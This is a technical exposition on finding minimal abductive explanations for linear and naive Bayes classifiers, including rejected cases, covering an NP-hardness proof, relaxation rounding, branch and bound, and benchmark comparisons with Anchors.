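For each class, a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probability of the class by the probability of each observed feature value within that class, then picks the class with the higher product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and subtracting one sum from the other gives a score whose sign determines the class. Each feature value contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in class +1 to its probability in class −1. Zero has no logarithm, so Marques-Silva and colleagues use a large negative number in place of the logarithm of a zero probability.

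An extended linear classifier uses a linear score whose features may be categorical as well as numerical. Sorting finds the smallest explanation for all such classifiers because each feature still has its own gain.

Their example predicts whether a radio listener is young (class +1) or older (class −1) from whether the listener likes each of four stations. Only 10% of listeners are young, which gives a constant of −2.19. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4:

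| Station | Answer | Probability if young | Probability if older | Contribution | Lowest possible contribution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | likes | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 |
| 2 | dislikes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.95 | −2.95 | 5.90 |
| 3 | likes | 0.02 | 0.34 | −2.83 | −2.83 | 0.00 |
| 4 | dislikes | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

The score is 2.56, so the classifier predicts that the listener is young. The lowest possible score is −12.26, so the required gain is 12.26. Stations 1 and 2 together provide 12.33, which is just enough. The original probabilities give the same result. In the worst case, the listener likes both station 3 and station 4, and the product is still larger for young (0.000361) than for older (0.000344).

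Station 3 has no gain because liking it is already the answer that counts most against "young". Changing that answer could only raise the score, so no abductive explanation of this prediction includes it.

An explanation can also cover more inputs without getting longer if it sets only an upper or lower limit on each numerical feature. If a feature has a positive weight and the class is +1, raising its value can't change the decision. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore require only that such a feature be at least its observed value, or at most its observed value if the weight is negative. If the bank's model is linear and its score rises with income and falls with missed payments, the explanation would cover everyone with an income of 21,000 or less and at least two missed payments.

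Sorting also works when the classifier passes each feature through its own curve and adds up the results. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved that sorting finds the smallest explanation in polynomial time if one can efficiently compute the highest and lowest value of each curve. This is possible for splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces, and for any curve if each feature has only a fixed number of possible values. If the curves are neural networks with continuous inputs, computing those extremes is itself a hard problem.

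To sort the features, however, one doesn't need their exact gains. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, to narrow the range of each feature's possible gain until the ranges no longer overlap. They compared the result with deletion in the order in which the features were listed, letting each input vary only within a limited distance:

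| Dataset | Average size, sorted | Average size, listed order |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 16.58 |
| Credit | 3.76 | 12.42 |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.59 | 15.60 |

Deletion's explanations also guarantee the decision, so the extra features came entirely from the order of the features. Sorting was also faster on the first two datasets, but on the third it took 318 seconds on average, compared with 146 for deletion. Sorting depends on each feature having a separate effect on the score. Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding a smallest explanation becomes hard again when parts of the model depend on several features jointly.

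### Listing every explanation

Marques-Silva and colleagues also found a way to list all the abductive explanations of a classified input without an integer programming solver. Their search goes through the features in descending order of gain and considers two options for each, first fixing it and then leaving it free. Two rules keep the search short:

- When the total gain exceeds the requirement, the search reports the fixed features as an explanation and goes no further along that branch.
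- If the requirement would be out of reach even with all the remaining features fixed, the search skips the branch.

With a threshold of zero, the input (10, 7, 7, 1, 1) has a required gain of 15. The search fixes features 1 and 2, reaches a total of 17, and reports {1, 2}. It then frees feature 2, fixes feature 3 and reports {1, 3}. With both 2 and 3 free, the total could reach only 12, so it skips that branch. Finally, it frees feature 1. The other four features total 16, and all of them are necessary, so the last explanation is {2, 3, 4, 5}.

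Every reported set is subset-minimal. The total did not exceed the requirement before the last feature was added, and that feature has the lowest gain in the set, so removing any other feature would also leave the total too low. The search also finds every explanation, because it skips only sets that are insufficient or that add unnecessary features to a sufficient set.

Every branch that the search enters contains at least one explanation, so after the initial sort, the time between one explanation and the next grows only linearly with the number of features. The first explanation is always a smallest one, but the rest aren't necessarily in order of size. Finding them all can still take a very long time. If 32 features have equal gains and any 16 of them are enough but 15 are not, there are 601,080,390 explanations, all of the same size.

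### Tests on naive Bayes classifiers

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their program, XPXLC, on 37 datasets with up to 32 features each. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on each dataset, with an average test accuracy of 77.7%. XPXLC then listed up to a million explanations for each of 94,174 inputs. Finding a single explanation took at most a few tens of microseconds. Listing them took 0.23 seconds per input on average and never more than 12 seconds.

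The program found an average of 29,207.5 explanations per input. The counts ranged from one to the cap of a million, so the true average may be higher. The total was about 2.75 billion, so fewer than 3% of the inputs can have reached the cap. But those few could account for most of the average, so a typical input may have far fewer than 29,000 explanations.

XPXLC was compared with STEP, a tool that uses the older approach of compiling the classifier into a decision diagram. STEP accepts only binary features, so the data were one-hot encoded and the classifiers retrained for this comparison. With limits of two hours and 32 GB of memory, STEP compiled only 9 of the 37 classifiers, running out of memory on 19 and out of time on 9. The successful compilations took between 1 and 4,300 seconds. A classifier needs compiling only once, but even excluding that time, STEP took 4 to 20 times as long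 as XPXLC to list the explanations.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also used the complete lists to examine the output of Anchors. For two datasets, they checked whether the features in each Anchors rule were among those that appeared most often in the abductive explanations. Most rules overlapped substantially with these common features, but for more than 2,000 inputs there was no overlap. The researchers take this as a sign that those rules are less trustworthy. However, a valid abductive explanation can also consist entirely of less common features, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that a rule is wrong.

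### Choosing among many explanations

A decision may have thousands of explanations, and several may tie for smallest. Someone who sees only {1, 2} could wrongly conclude that feature 3 is irrelevant, although {1, 3} guarantees the same decision. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes choosing which explanation to show a user as a challenge for the field.

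*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes summarizing all the abductive explanations by scoring each feature by the share of them that include it. This requires listing every explanation or estimating the shares, and the scores can be misleading. If the threshold for the input (10, 7, 7, 1, 1) were −6.5, the required gain would be 8.5 and there would be four explanations: {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}. Feature 1 guarantees the decision by itself but appears in only one of them, so its score is 25%. Features 4 and 5 score 50% each, although their gains are a tenth as large.

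The same paper also defines a weighted version, in which a feature gets more credit for appearing in a shorter explanation. The features in each explanation share one point equally, and a feature's score is its average share over all the explanations. Feature 1 then scores highest, at 25%, followed by features 2 and 3 at about 21% each and features 4 and 5 at about 17% each.

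## Why can sorting fail when the score must stay between two limits?

Sorting works for a single limit because each feature then has one gain. In a rejected case, each feature has two gains, the amount that fixing it lowers the highest reachable score and the amount that fixing it raises the lowest. A feature that lowers the highest score a lot may barely raise the lowest. In the five-feature example, the gains (p_j, q_j) are (5, 5), (6, 1), (1, 6), (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), and the gains of the fixed features must add up to at least 6.8 of each kind.

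An obvious compromise is to sort by the sum of the two gains. Feature 1 comes first, with a sum of 10. Adding feature 2 brings the totals to 11 and 6, so the lower gain is still 0.8 short, and the method also has to fix feature 3. It returns {1, 2, 3}, although {2, 3} is enough. Other rules fail too (ties go to the lower-numbered feature):

| Rule for picking the next feature | Order of picks | Size |
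|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of gains | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Highest upper gain | 2, 1, 4 | 3 |
| Highest lower gain | 3, 1, 4 | 3 |
| Highest value of the smaller gain | 1, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Largest reduction in what the two totals still lack | 1, 4, 2 | 3 |

All five rules pick feature 1 first or second, and no pair that includes feature 1 is sufficient. Feature 1 looks best on its own because it helps with both limits. Features 2 and 3 are better together because each supplies what the other lacks, which a ranking of single features can't take into account. The last rule recalculates after every pick, but it still keeps feature 1 once it has picked it.

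The greedy answer is only one feature too long here, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose ten features each have gains of (100, 1), an eleventh has (90, 10), and the required totals are 100 and 10. Sorting by the sum puts the first ten ahead, 101 against 100, and all ten must be fixed before their lower gains total 10. Deletion in the opposite order frees the eleventh feature first and then cannot free any of the others, so it ends at the same set. These ten features are a valid abductive explanation, but the eleventh feature and any one of the others would have been enough.

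### When sorting is still exact

Sorting can still find the smallest explanation of some rejections. The following cases follow directly from the two constraints, though they don't come from the published work on explanations.

In the simplest case, one limit holds before any feature is fixed. For example, if s_max(∅) ≤ t+, no input can score above the upper limit, so only the lower limit matters and sorting features by lower gain finds a smallest explanation.

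Sorting for one limit and then checking the other is still worthwhile when both matter. If the sorted set satisfies both limits, it is a smallest explanation, because no smaller set satisfies even the first. In the example, sorting by upper gain reaches 6.8 with {1, 2}, but the lower gains of that set total 6, slightly less than required. If the lower threshold were −9 instead of −8.2, the required lower gain would be 6, and this check would prove that {1, 2} has minimum size.

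Sorting is also exact if a single order ranks the features from largest to smallest by both gains. The first k features in that order then have the highest total of each gain among all sets of k features, so adding features in that order until both requirements are met gives a smallest explanation. Such an order exists, for example, when every observed value is in the middle of its domain, because each feature's two gains are then equal.

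Two features conflict only if one has the higher gain on one side and the other has the higher gain on the other side. Otherwise, one feature is at least as good as the other on both sides, and replacing the worse one with the better one never breaks the guarantee. Feature 1 is at least as good as features 4 and 5 on both sides, so the search for a smallest explanation can skip any set that includes 4 or 5 but not 1. Features 1, 2 and 3 all conflict with one another.

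Less obviously, sorting also works when every observed value is at one end of its domain, as it always is for yes/no features. Each feature can then move the score in only one direction, so at least one of its gains is zero. The two constraints therefore involve separate groups of features, and one can sort each group by its own gain and combine the results. This makes the smallest explanation of a rejection easy to find for a linear model with only yes/no features. If a few features have values between the ends, one can try every way of fixing or freeing those few and sort the rest each time, which takes 1,024 rounds of sorting for ten such features.

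### Bounds from two separate sorts

Sorting gives useful bounds on the size of the smallest explanation even when it doesn't find that explanation. It finds k_up, the smallest number of features that satisfies the upper limit alone, and k_low, the smallest number that satisfies the lower limit alone.

Every sufficient set satisfies both limits, so its size is at least the larger of k_up and k_low. The union of the two sorted sets also satisfies both limits, so the minimum size is at most k_up + k_low. That sum is at most twice the larger number, so the union has at most twice as many features as the smallest sufficient set.

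In the example, sorting gives {1, 2} for the upper limit and {1, 3} for the lower limit, so k_up = k_low = 2. The smallest explanation therefore has between 2 and 4 features. Because the two sets share feature 1, their union is {1, 2, 3}, which narrows the range to 2 or 3. In the case with eleven features, one feature is enough for each limit, and combining them gives a smallest explanation right away.

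The minimum equals the larger number, at the lower end of the range, if both gains rank the features in the same order. It equals the sum, at the upper end, if every value is at an end of its domain and both limits matter.

### A proof that the program is NP-hard

Fernandes and Rocha call their program for rejected cases NP-hard but don't prove it. The NP-hardness of binary integer programs in general doesn't prove it either, because the program for a classified case is also a binary integer program, and sorting solves it. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that equal objective coefficients make that program easy, but they don't make the program easy when there are two limits.

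The following proof, which isn't from their paper, starts from a version of the partition problem. Given 2m positive integers a_1, …, a_2m with a total of 2S, the question is whether exactly m of them add up to S. This is NP-complete. (The ordinary partition problem, which doesn't restrict how many integers are in each half, reduces to it. Given n integers, add 1 to each and include n more integers equal to 1. Any subset of the original integers can then be padded to n members, and every choice of n members contains the same n added ones.)

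Let M be larger than every a_j, and create a feature for each integer with these gains:

p_j = a_j and q_j = M − a_j

The required totals are S for the upper gain and mM − S for the lower gain. Suppose we fix k features whose integers add up to A. Their upper gains total A and their lower gains total kM − A, so the two constraints become

A ≥ S and A ≤ S + (k − m)M.

If k is less than m, the second inequality puts A below S, which contradicts the first. If k equals m, the two inequalities require A = S. The smallest explanation therefore has m features if some m of the integers add up to S, and more than m otherwise. A fast method for finding smallest explanations would also solve this partition problem quickly, so finding them is NP-hard.

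These gains can come from a very simple classifier in which each feature j has weight 1, domain [0, M] and observed value M − a_j. We choose b so that the score is 0, and set t+ = S and t− = S − mM. The problem is therefore hard even when all the features have the same weight and domain and differ only in their observed values.

For example, take the integers 3, 5, 6 and 8, so that m = 2 and S = 11, and let M = 11. The gains are (3, 8), (5, 6), (6, 5) and (8, 3), and both required totals are 11. The first and last features together meet both requirements exactly, as do the middle two. If 10 replaces 8, then S = 12 and no two of the integers add up to 12, so the smallest explanation has three features.

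*Multistage Knapsack* (Bampis, Escoffier and Teiller, 2019) cites the result that deciding whether K objects fit within two capacities at once is NP-complete. Freeing as many features as possible is the same problem, with the room above and below the score as the two capacities.

*A PTAS for Non-Adaptive Stochastic Top-k Sum under General Combinatorial Constraints* (Liu, 2026) gives the closest published proof, for a program with two minimum requirements and equal costs. The proof starts from Subset Sum, which asks whether some integers in a list add up to a given target. The number of integers in the sum isn't known in advance, so Liu builds a separate program for each possible count.

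*Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximating Vector Knapsack* (Bringmann, Kulik and Węgrzycki, 2026) describes a similar construction for the two-capacity problem, starting from k-SUM, which asks whether k of n given numbers add up to zero. For explanations, this means that deciding whether k features can be freed is at least as hard as k-SUM. Trying every combination takes about n^k steps, and the best known methods take roughly n^(k/2).

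### What the hardness result rules out

Unless P = NP, no method finds the smallest explanation of every rejection in polynomial time. In October 2026 OpenAI released a faster algorithm for k-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. The algorithm refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long such problems must take. But it doesn't speed up Subset Sum, which still takes about 2^(n/2) steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

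A technique called meet in the middle can also solve the program for a rejected case with n features in roughly 2^(n/2) steps. It splits the features into two halves and lists every subset of each half with its size and its two total gains. It then groups the second half's subsets by size, sorts each group by upper gain, and records the highest lower gain from each position onward. For each subset of the first half, a quick search finds whether a subset of the second half of a given size can supply the missing gains. With 30 features, each half has only 32,768 subsets, while the full set has more than a billion.

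### A fast method for small whole numbers

The problem is much easier if the gains are small whole numbers, as they often are in a points-based scoring system. The table method for unequal costs, which stores the highest gain for each total cost, needs one more dimension here.

Let R be the required upper gain, rounded up to a whole number, and let B(k, A) be the highest total lower gain of any k features whose upper gains total at least A. At first, B(0, 0) = 0 and every other entry is minus infinity, meaning that no such set has been found. The program then goes through the features one at a time. For each feature j, it updates the entries from the largest k to the smallest:

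B(k, A) ← the larger of B(k, A) and B(k − 1, max(0, A − p_j)) + q_j

The first option leaves feature j free and the second fixes it. Working from the largest k down ensures that no set uses the same feature twice. The minimum size is the smallest k for which B(k, R) reaches the required lower gain. Recording the option chosen at each step makes it possible to recover the set.

Only the upper gains have to be whole numbers. In the example, doubling them gives 10, 12, 2, 3 and 3, and the doubled requirement, 13.6, rounds up to 14. No single feature reaches 14, so B(1, 14) stays at minus infinity. Four pairs reach it, and the highest total lower gain among them is 7, from {2, 3}. Since 7 is above the required 6.8, the minimum size is 2.

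The method takes about n²R steps. With 20 features and a required upper gain of 50 points, the table has 21 × 51 = 1,071 entries, and updating it for every feature takes about 21,000 steps. An alternative table has one dimension for each total and stores the fewest features that reach each pair of totals. Liu mentions a method of this kind for the two-capacity knapsack, whose running time is proportional to the number of items times the product of the two capacities.

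This speed doesn't contradict the hardness proof, because the table grows with the value of R, not its number of digits. If R has 20 digits, the table is far too large to store. Weights learned from data usually have many decimal places, so converting them to whole numbers without rounding produces values of about this size.

Rounding the gains can still give the exact minimum size. If we round every upper gain down, any set that still meets the requirement is sufficient, so the size of the smallest such set is an upper bound on the minimum. If we round every upper gain up, every sufficient set still meets the requirement, so the size of the smallest set that meets it is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, that value is the exact minimum. In the example, rounding down to whole numbers gives gains of 5, 6, 1, 1 and 1, and {2, 3} still reaches the required 7, so the upper bound is 2.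 Rounding up gives 5, 6, 1, 2 and 2, and no single feature reaches 7, so the lower bound is also 2.

### Rounding up the linear relaxation

The linear relaxation of this program has an optimal solution with at most two fractional variables, which explains much of why solvers can handle the program. The relaxation always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, returns such a solution. With n variables, a corner is a point where n independent constraints hold with equality. At most two of these can be the limits on the score. The others must have the form z_j = 0 or z_j = 1, so at least n − 2 variables are whole numbers.

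*Approximating Quadratic 0-1 Programming via SOCP* (2013) gives the same argument for a knapsack with any number of budget constraints. Bampis and colleagues credit the general result to Caprara and colleagues. The result also applies to explanations, because replacing each z_j with 1 − z_j turns minimum requirements into budgets.

One can check the relaxation's minimum in the example by hand. Adding the two constraints gives

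10z1 + 7z2 + 7z3 + 3z4 + 3z5 ≥ 13.6.

The smallest selection that reaches 13.6 uses all of feature 1, which contributes 10, and gets the remaining 3.6 from equal fractions of features 2 and 3, which contribute 7 each when used in full. Its size is 1 + 3.6/7, or about 1.51 features.

Rounding every fractional variable up to 1 always gives a sufficient set, because gains are never negative. Here it gives {1, 2, 3}, which has one feature more than the minimum, and the excess is never larger than one. Suppose the solution has h variables equal to 1 and two fractional ones. Its variables sum to more than h, so every sufficient set has at least h + 1 features, and rounding up gives h + 2. If only one variable is fractional, rounding up gives h + 1, which is the minimum. If no variable is fractional, the solution is already a smallest explanation.

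The same argument works for m constraints with nonnegative gains. At most m variables are fractional, so rounding up gives at most m − 1 more features than the minimum. With one constraint, the excess is zero and rounding up is equivalent to sorting, because the relaxation uses whole features in descending order of gain and a fraction of the last one it needs. The bound gets weaker as the number of constraints grows, which matters for classifiers with many classes.

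Rounding up is an old technique for programs with minimum requirements. *Covering and packing mixed-integer linear programs with a fixed number of constraints* (2025) builds on a method that Frieze and Clarke published in 1984. When items have different costs, rounding up an expensive one could raise the total a lot, so the method solves a relaxation for every small set of items and rounds up each solution. Explanations don't need this if every feature counts equally toward the explanation's size.

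It is therefore easy to find an explanation within one feature of the minimum. Bringmann and colleagues cite an algorithm that solves the relaxation in time proportional to the number of items when the number of constraints is fixed. If V is the relaxation's minimum, the smallest explanation has either V features, rounded up to a whole number, or one more. The only computationally hard part is deciding between these two sizes.

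This also explains why an approximation scheme can't avoid the difficulty. Liu shows that, unless P = NP, no method can get within every chosen percentage of the minimum in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and the precision. With n features, the minimum is at most n, so a relative error below 1/n would amount to less than one feature, and the method would have to return the exact answer.

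For an image explanation with hundreds of pixels, one unnecessary pixel hardly matters, and rounding up may be good enough. An extra feature matters more when the choice is between two features and three. In that case, one can try the deletion method on the rounded set. In the example, feature 1 is the only member of {1, 2, 3} that can be dropped, so deletion finds {2, 3}. Deletion doesn't always reach the minimum size, because the rounded set may be larger than the minimum even when none of its features can be dropped.

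### Branch and bound

To find the exact minimum, solvers typically use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and uses relaxations to discard those that can't contain a better solution. It keeps the best sufficient set found so far, and works as follows:

1. Solve the relaxation and round its minimum up to a whole number. This is a lower bound for the current problem.
2. If the bound is no lower than the size of the best set so far, discard the problem.
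3. If the relaxation's solution has only whole numbers, it is optimal for the current problem. Save it if it is smaller than the best set so far.
4. Otherwise, pick a fractional variable and create two new problems, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1.

In the example, the first relaxation gives a lower bound of 2, and rounding up its solution gives the first sufficient set, {1, 2, 3}. The solver now only has to check whether a sufficient set of two features exists. Suppose it branches on z2.

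With z2 = 0, the relaxation needs a minimum of 2.2 features to reach the required upper gain, using all of features 1 and 4 and a fifth of feature 5. A whole-number solution in this branch therefore needs at least three features. It can't improve on {1, 2, 3}, so the solver discards the branch.

With z2 = 1, the fixed features still lack 0.8 of upper gain and 5.8 of lower gain. The relaxation sets z3 to 5.8/6, or about 0.97, for a total of 1.97. Rounding up gives {2, 3}. The size of this set, two, matches the initial lower bound, so the solver can stop after solving three relaxations instead of checking 32 subsets.

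Solvers also simplify the program before this search starts, and they add constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. Bringmann and colleagues also list dynamic programming and Lagrangian relaxation among the exact methods for knapsacks with several capacities. Lagrangian relaxation moves a constraint into the objective, with a penalty for violating it. If we do this to both score limits, each feature gets a single adjusted cost, and the remaining problem is easy to solve.

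The search can still take exponential time. For the features built in the hardness proof, setting every z_j to one half satisfies both constraints exactly, with a total of m. The relaxation's minimum is therefore m whether or not the integers can be split evenly. If they can't, the solver has to rule out every set of m features, and its first lower bound excludes none of them. With 60 integers, there are more than 10¹⁷ such sets, although the solver can discard many of them together.

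The smallest explanation of a trained classifier's decision is often easier to find, because the relaxation's minimum is rarely a whole number. If the minimum is 20.3, a set of 21 features has roughly 0.7 of a feature's worth of gain to spare, and there may be many ways to swap features so that both totals are high enough. If it is 20.98, there is almost nothing to spare, and the solver may need a long search to find a set of 21 features or to prove that the smallest explanation has 22.

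## What have tests on linear models with a reject option shown?

Solvers have quickly found the smallest explanations for trained classifiers' rejections. Fernandes and Rocha's program, MINABRO, took 0.17 seconds on average to explain rejected images with 784 pixels, and less than 0.006 seconds for rejected cases with up to 60 features. They compared it with a deletion method, which guarantees that the explanation is sufficient for the decision but not that it is the smallest, and with Anchors, which provides neither guarantee.

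### How Anchors finds its rules

An anchor is a rule under which a classifier almost always makes the same decision. Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require a precision of at least 95% and estimate it by sampling. For tabular data, each sample keeps the values of the features in the rule and takes the other values from one row of a validation dataset.

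The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. In each round it keeps the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision, drawing extra samples when candidates are hard to tell apart. It returns the rule that applies to the most inputs among those that reach 95% precision with high confidence. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any model.

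This procedure can't rule out exceptions. A rule with 95% precision may fail for one sampled input in twenty, and the precision is an estimate. The procedure also never tests many combinations of the free features' values, because each sample takes all its free values from the same row.

Suppose the features in the five-feature example are independent and uniformly distributed over their domains. The classifier then rejects 95.1% of inputs, those with scores between −8.2 and 8.2, so the empty rule is precise enough to count as an anchor for the rejection. Guaranteeing the rejection requires fixing two features, because the classifier doesn't reject the other 4.9%.

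Exceptions are common in practice. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* used a solver to search for exceptions to Anchors rules for boosted trees, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The solver found at least one exception to 3.0% of the rules for a dataset of loans, and to between 80.5% and 99.7% of the rules for each of the other four datasets. In a small example about animals, Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" to explain why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. A rule that guarantees "reptile" needs six conditions instead of four.

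A rule fails this check if it has even one exception, so the failure rates don't mean the rules were usually wrong. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied their rules to test data, the average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7%, depending on the dataset and model. But they describe an anchor as a rule that makes changes to the other features irrelevant. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a set of features with that property should pass the logical check for an abductive explanation.

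In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022), Artelt, Visser and Hammer also used sampling to explain rejections, by fitting a small decision tree to sampled inputs near the rejected one. To test this method, they added noise to 30% of the features and explained the rejections that resulted. On average, the tree used only 18% to 58% of the noisy features, depending on the dataset and classifier.

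### The deletion method against Anchors

The deletion method in the comparison comes from Rocha Filho and colleagues, and Fernandes and Rocha call it AbLinRO. For each feature, it uses a linear programming solver to check whether freeing that feature would let the score cross a threshold.

Rocha Filho and colleagues tested the method on linear support vector machines for six datasets with 4 to 60 features. They scaled every feature to [0, 1], trained on 70% of each dataset, and explained the decisions for the whole dataset. To set the rejection thresholds, they tried 100 pairs, from 1% to 100% of the highest and lowest scores in the training data. They kept the pair with the lowest weighted sum of errors and rejections, where rejections had a weight of 0.24. Anchors has no reject option, so they treated rejection as a third class.

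AbLinRO was up to 286 times faster than Anchors, on class +1 of Sonar, a dataset with 60 features. AbLinRO took 0.86 seconds on average there, and Anchors took 246. The gap was much smaller with few features. On class +1 of Iris, which has four features, AbLinRO took 0.04 seconds and Anchors took 0.05.

AbLinRO also gave the shorter explanation on average in 11 of 17 comparisons, one for each class of each dataset, with rejection counted as a class. For one class of the Wine data it used an average of 7.44 features and Anchors used 12.98, but for the other class it used 7.04 and Anchors used 2.80. One possible reason AbLinRO can need fewer features, despite its guarantee, is that Anchors often limits a feature to a range, such as "petal length above 1.5" (an example from a later paper by Rocha Filho and colleagues). A range restricts the score less than an exact value does, so a rule may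 need more conditions. Anchors rules can also be long for inputs close to a decision boundary, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, and a reject option adds a second boundary.

### How much shorter are the smallest explanations?

Fernandes and Rocha used logistic regression on ten datasets. They again scaled the features to [0, 1] and trained on 70% of the data, but explained only test cases. They set the thresholds on the training data with a rejection weight of 0.24, except for Credit Card, where they lowered it to 0.04 because 0.24 led to no rejections in the test set. Because AbLinRO and Anchors were slow, they explained only part of the test set for Credit Card, Covertype and MNIST (limited here to the digits 3 and 8).

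The table gives the average number of features in an explanation. The number of rejected cases can be calculated from the rejection rate and the number of cases explained.

| Dataset | Features | Rejected cases | Rejected, MINABRO | Rejected, AbLinRO | Classified, MINABRO | Classified, AbLinRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 242 | 2.60 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Vertebral Column | 6 | 35 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 4.34 | 4.41 |
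| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 3 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 38 | 6.84 | 6.61 | 7.15 | 7.44 |
| Credit Card | 29 | 9 | 17.33 | 20.44 | 15.76 | 20.33 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 34 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Covertype | 54 | 83 | 43.57 | 44.51 | 20.06 | 22.64 |
| Spambase | 57 | 942 | 44.03 | 48.89 | 28.20 | 30.19 |
| Sonar | 60 | 45 | 39.33 | 48.80 | 42.33 | 52.44 |
| MNIST (3 or 8) | 784 | 3 | 533.0 | 573.3 | 253.2 | 361.3 |

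A smallest explanation can't be longer than any other abductive explanation, so the tests only needed to measure how much shorter it is. For rejected cases, MINABRO's explanations were between zero and about 20% shorter than AbLinRO's. The difference was 9.5 features on Sonar but less than one on Covertype, and the two methods tied on three of the smaller datasets. The largest reduction was for classified MNIST images, where MINABRO's explanations were 30% shorter. That reduction doesn't require integer programming, because sorting the features is enough to find a smallest explanation for classified cases. AbLinRO would have found equally short explanations if it had tried to free the features in ascending order of gain.

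Anchors mostly returned much shorter rules. For rejected Sonar cases, for example, they averaged 2.04 features. But in the earlier tests, its rules for Sonar averaged between 51 and 58 features. The classifiers and thresholds were different, and perhaps the settings of Anchors were too, so little can be inferred from either result about how long its rules are in general.

Some of the short rules are useless. Anchors returned the empty rule for every rejected MNIST image, after running for five minutes on average. This rule implies that the classifier rejects nearly every image, but the classifier rejected only 7%. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that complex rules are hard to find by sampling when there are many features. On classified Credit Card cases, where the rules averaged 0.19 features, the empty rule often really is 95% precise, because almost all transactions belong to the same class.

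### Averages that contradict one another

The Heart Disease result for rejected cases can't be right if both methods explained the same cases under the same limits. With 38 rejected cases, the averages imply totals of 260 features for MINABRO and 251 for AbLinRO. A minimum-size explanation can't have more features than AbLinRO's explanation of the same case, so MINABRO's total should be at most 251.

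The two programs may have used different thresholds or cases, some of AbLinRO's sets may not have been sufficient, or MINABRO may have returned sets that weren't the smallest. Averages aren't enough to tell which of these happened, but computing s_max(E) and s_min(E) for each set would show whether it is sufficient. Fernandes and Rocha didn't report such a check. They left fidelity out of the experiments because, they argued, both methods guarantee it by construction, but a bug in the code could still break that guarantee.

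The MNIST results have a similar problem. Fernandes and Rocha show one rejected digit, which they call representative, with 417 pixels in MINABRO's explanation and 495 in AbLinRO's. But MINABRO's explanations for the three rejected digits average 533.0 pixels, with a standard deviation of 9.3. None of three numbers can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations from their average, so the shortest of these explanations should have at least 519 pixels. AbLinRO's 495 pixels are also too few for its average of 573.3 and standard deviation of 7.4. The example must therefore come from a different set of cases, a different classifier or different thresholds.

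Three cases are too few for a reliable average, for Pima as well as MNIST. The results for the other datasets are based on far more rejections. MINABRO's explanations of rejected cases were shorter than AbLinRO's by 10% for Spambase, 5% for Banknote and 2% for Covertype.

### Why explanations of rejections are often longer

On seven of the ten datasets, MINABRO's explanations had more features on average for rejected cases than for classified ones. The exceptions were Banknote, Heart Disease and Sonar. Fernandes and Rocha attribute the difference to a rejected case's score having two limits instead of one.

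The two constraints also give a more specific reason. Adding the limits on the free features' total upper gain, t+ − s(x), and total lower gain, s(x) − t−, gives

Σ_{j free} |w_j|(u_j − l_j) ≤ t+ − t−.

When every domain is [0, 1], as in these tests, the absolute weights of the free features in a rejected case can therefore add up to at most the width of the rejection region, wherever the score lies in that region. A classified case has no such cap, because more features can be free the further its score is from the threshold.

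A narrow rejection region therefore tends to produce long explanations. The region for Pima was 0.08 wide, and all three explanations included all eight features. In the earlier tests by Rocha Filho and colleagues, the region for Pima was 1.99 wide, and AbLinRO's explanations of 474 rejected cases averaged 4.71 features, slightly fewer than for either class. The classifiers were different, so the scale of their weights may also have affected the lengths. Still, a rejection doesn't always take more features to explain than a classification.

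The large difference between the two regions is surprising because both studies used a rejection weight of 0.24. On test data, the combined penalty for errors and rejections is 0.221 for the wide region and 0.253 for the narrow one. The later search may have missed a better pair of thresholds, although differences between the classifiers and test cases could also explain the gap. Four of the ten lower thresholds in the later tests are −0.01, which may be the smallest value the search tried. If so, some of the long explanations result from how the thresholds were chosen.

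The trained model can affect an explanation's length far more than the choice of explanation method does. For rejected Breast Cancer cases, AbLinRO needed an average of 27.08 of the 30 features with the support vector machine, but only 2.00 with logistic regression. The logistic regression model's rejection region was 0.98 wide, so the absolute weights of the 28 free features can't have added up to more than 0.98. Almost any explanation method would produce short explanations for such a model.

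### What the running times measure

MINABRO was about 160 to 920 times faster than AbLinRO on rejected cases. These are some of the average times per explanation, in milliseconds:

| Dataset | Features | MINABRO | AbLinRO | AbLinRO, per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 1.47 | 237 | 59 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 1.96 | 974 | 75 |
| Covertype | 54 | 4.78 | 3,360 | 62 |
| Sonar | 60 | 4.96 | 4,572 | 76 |
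| MNIST | 784 | 167.26 | 64,727 | 83 |

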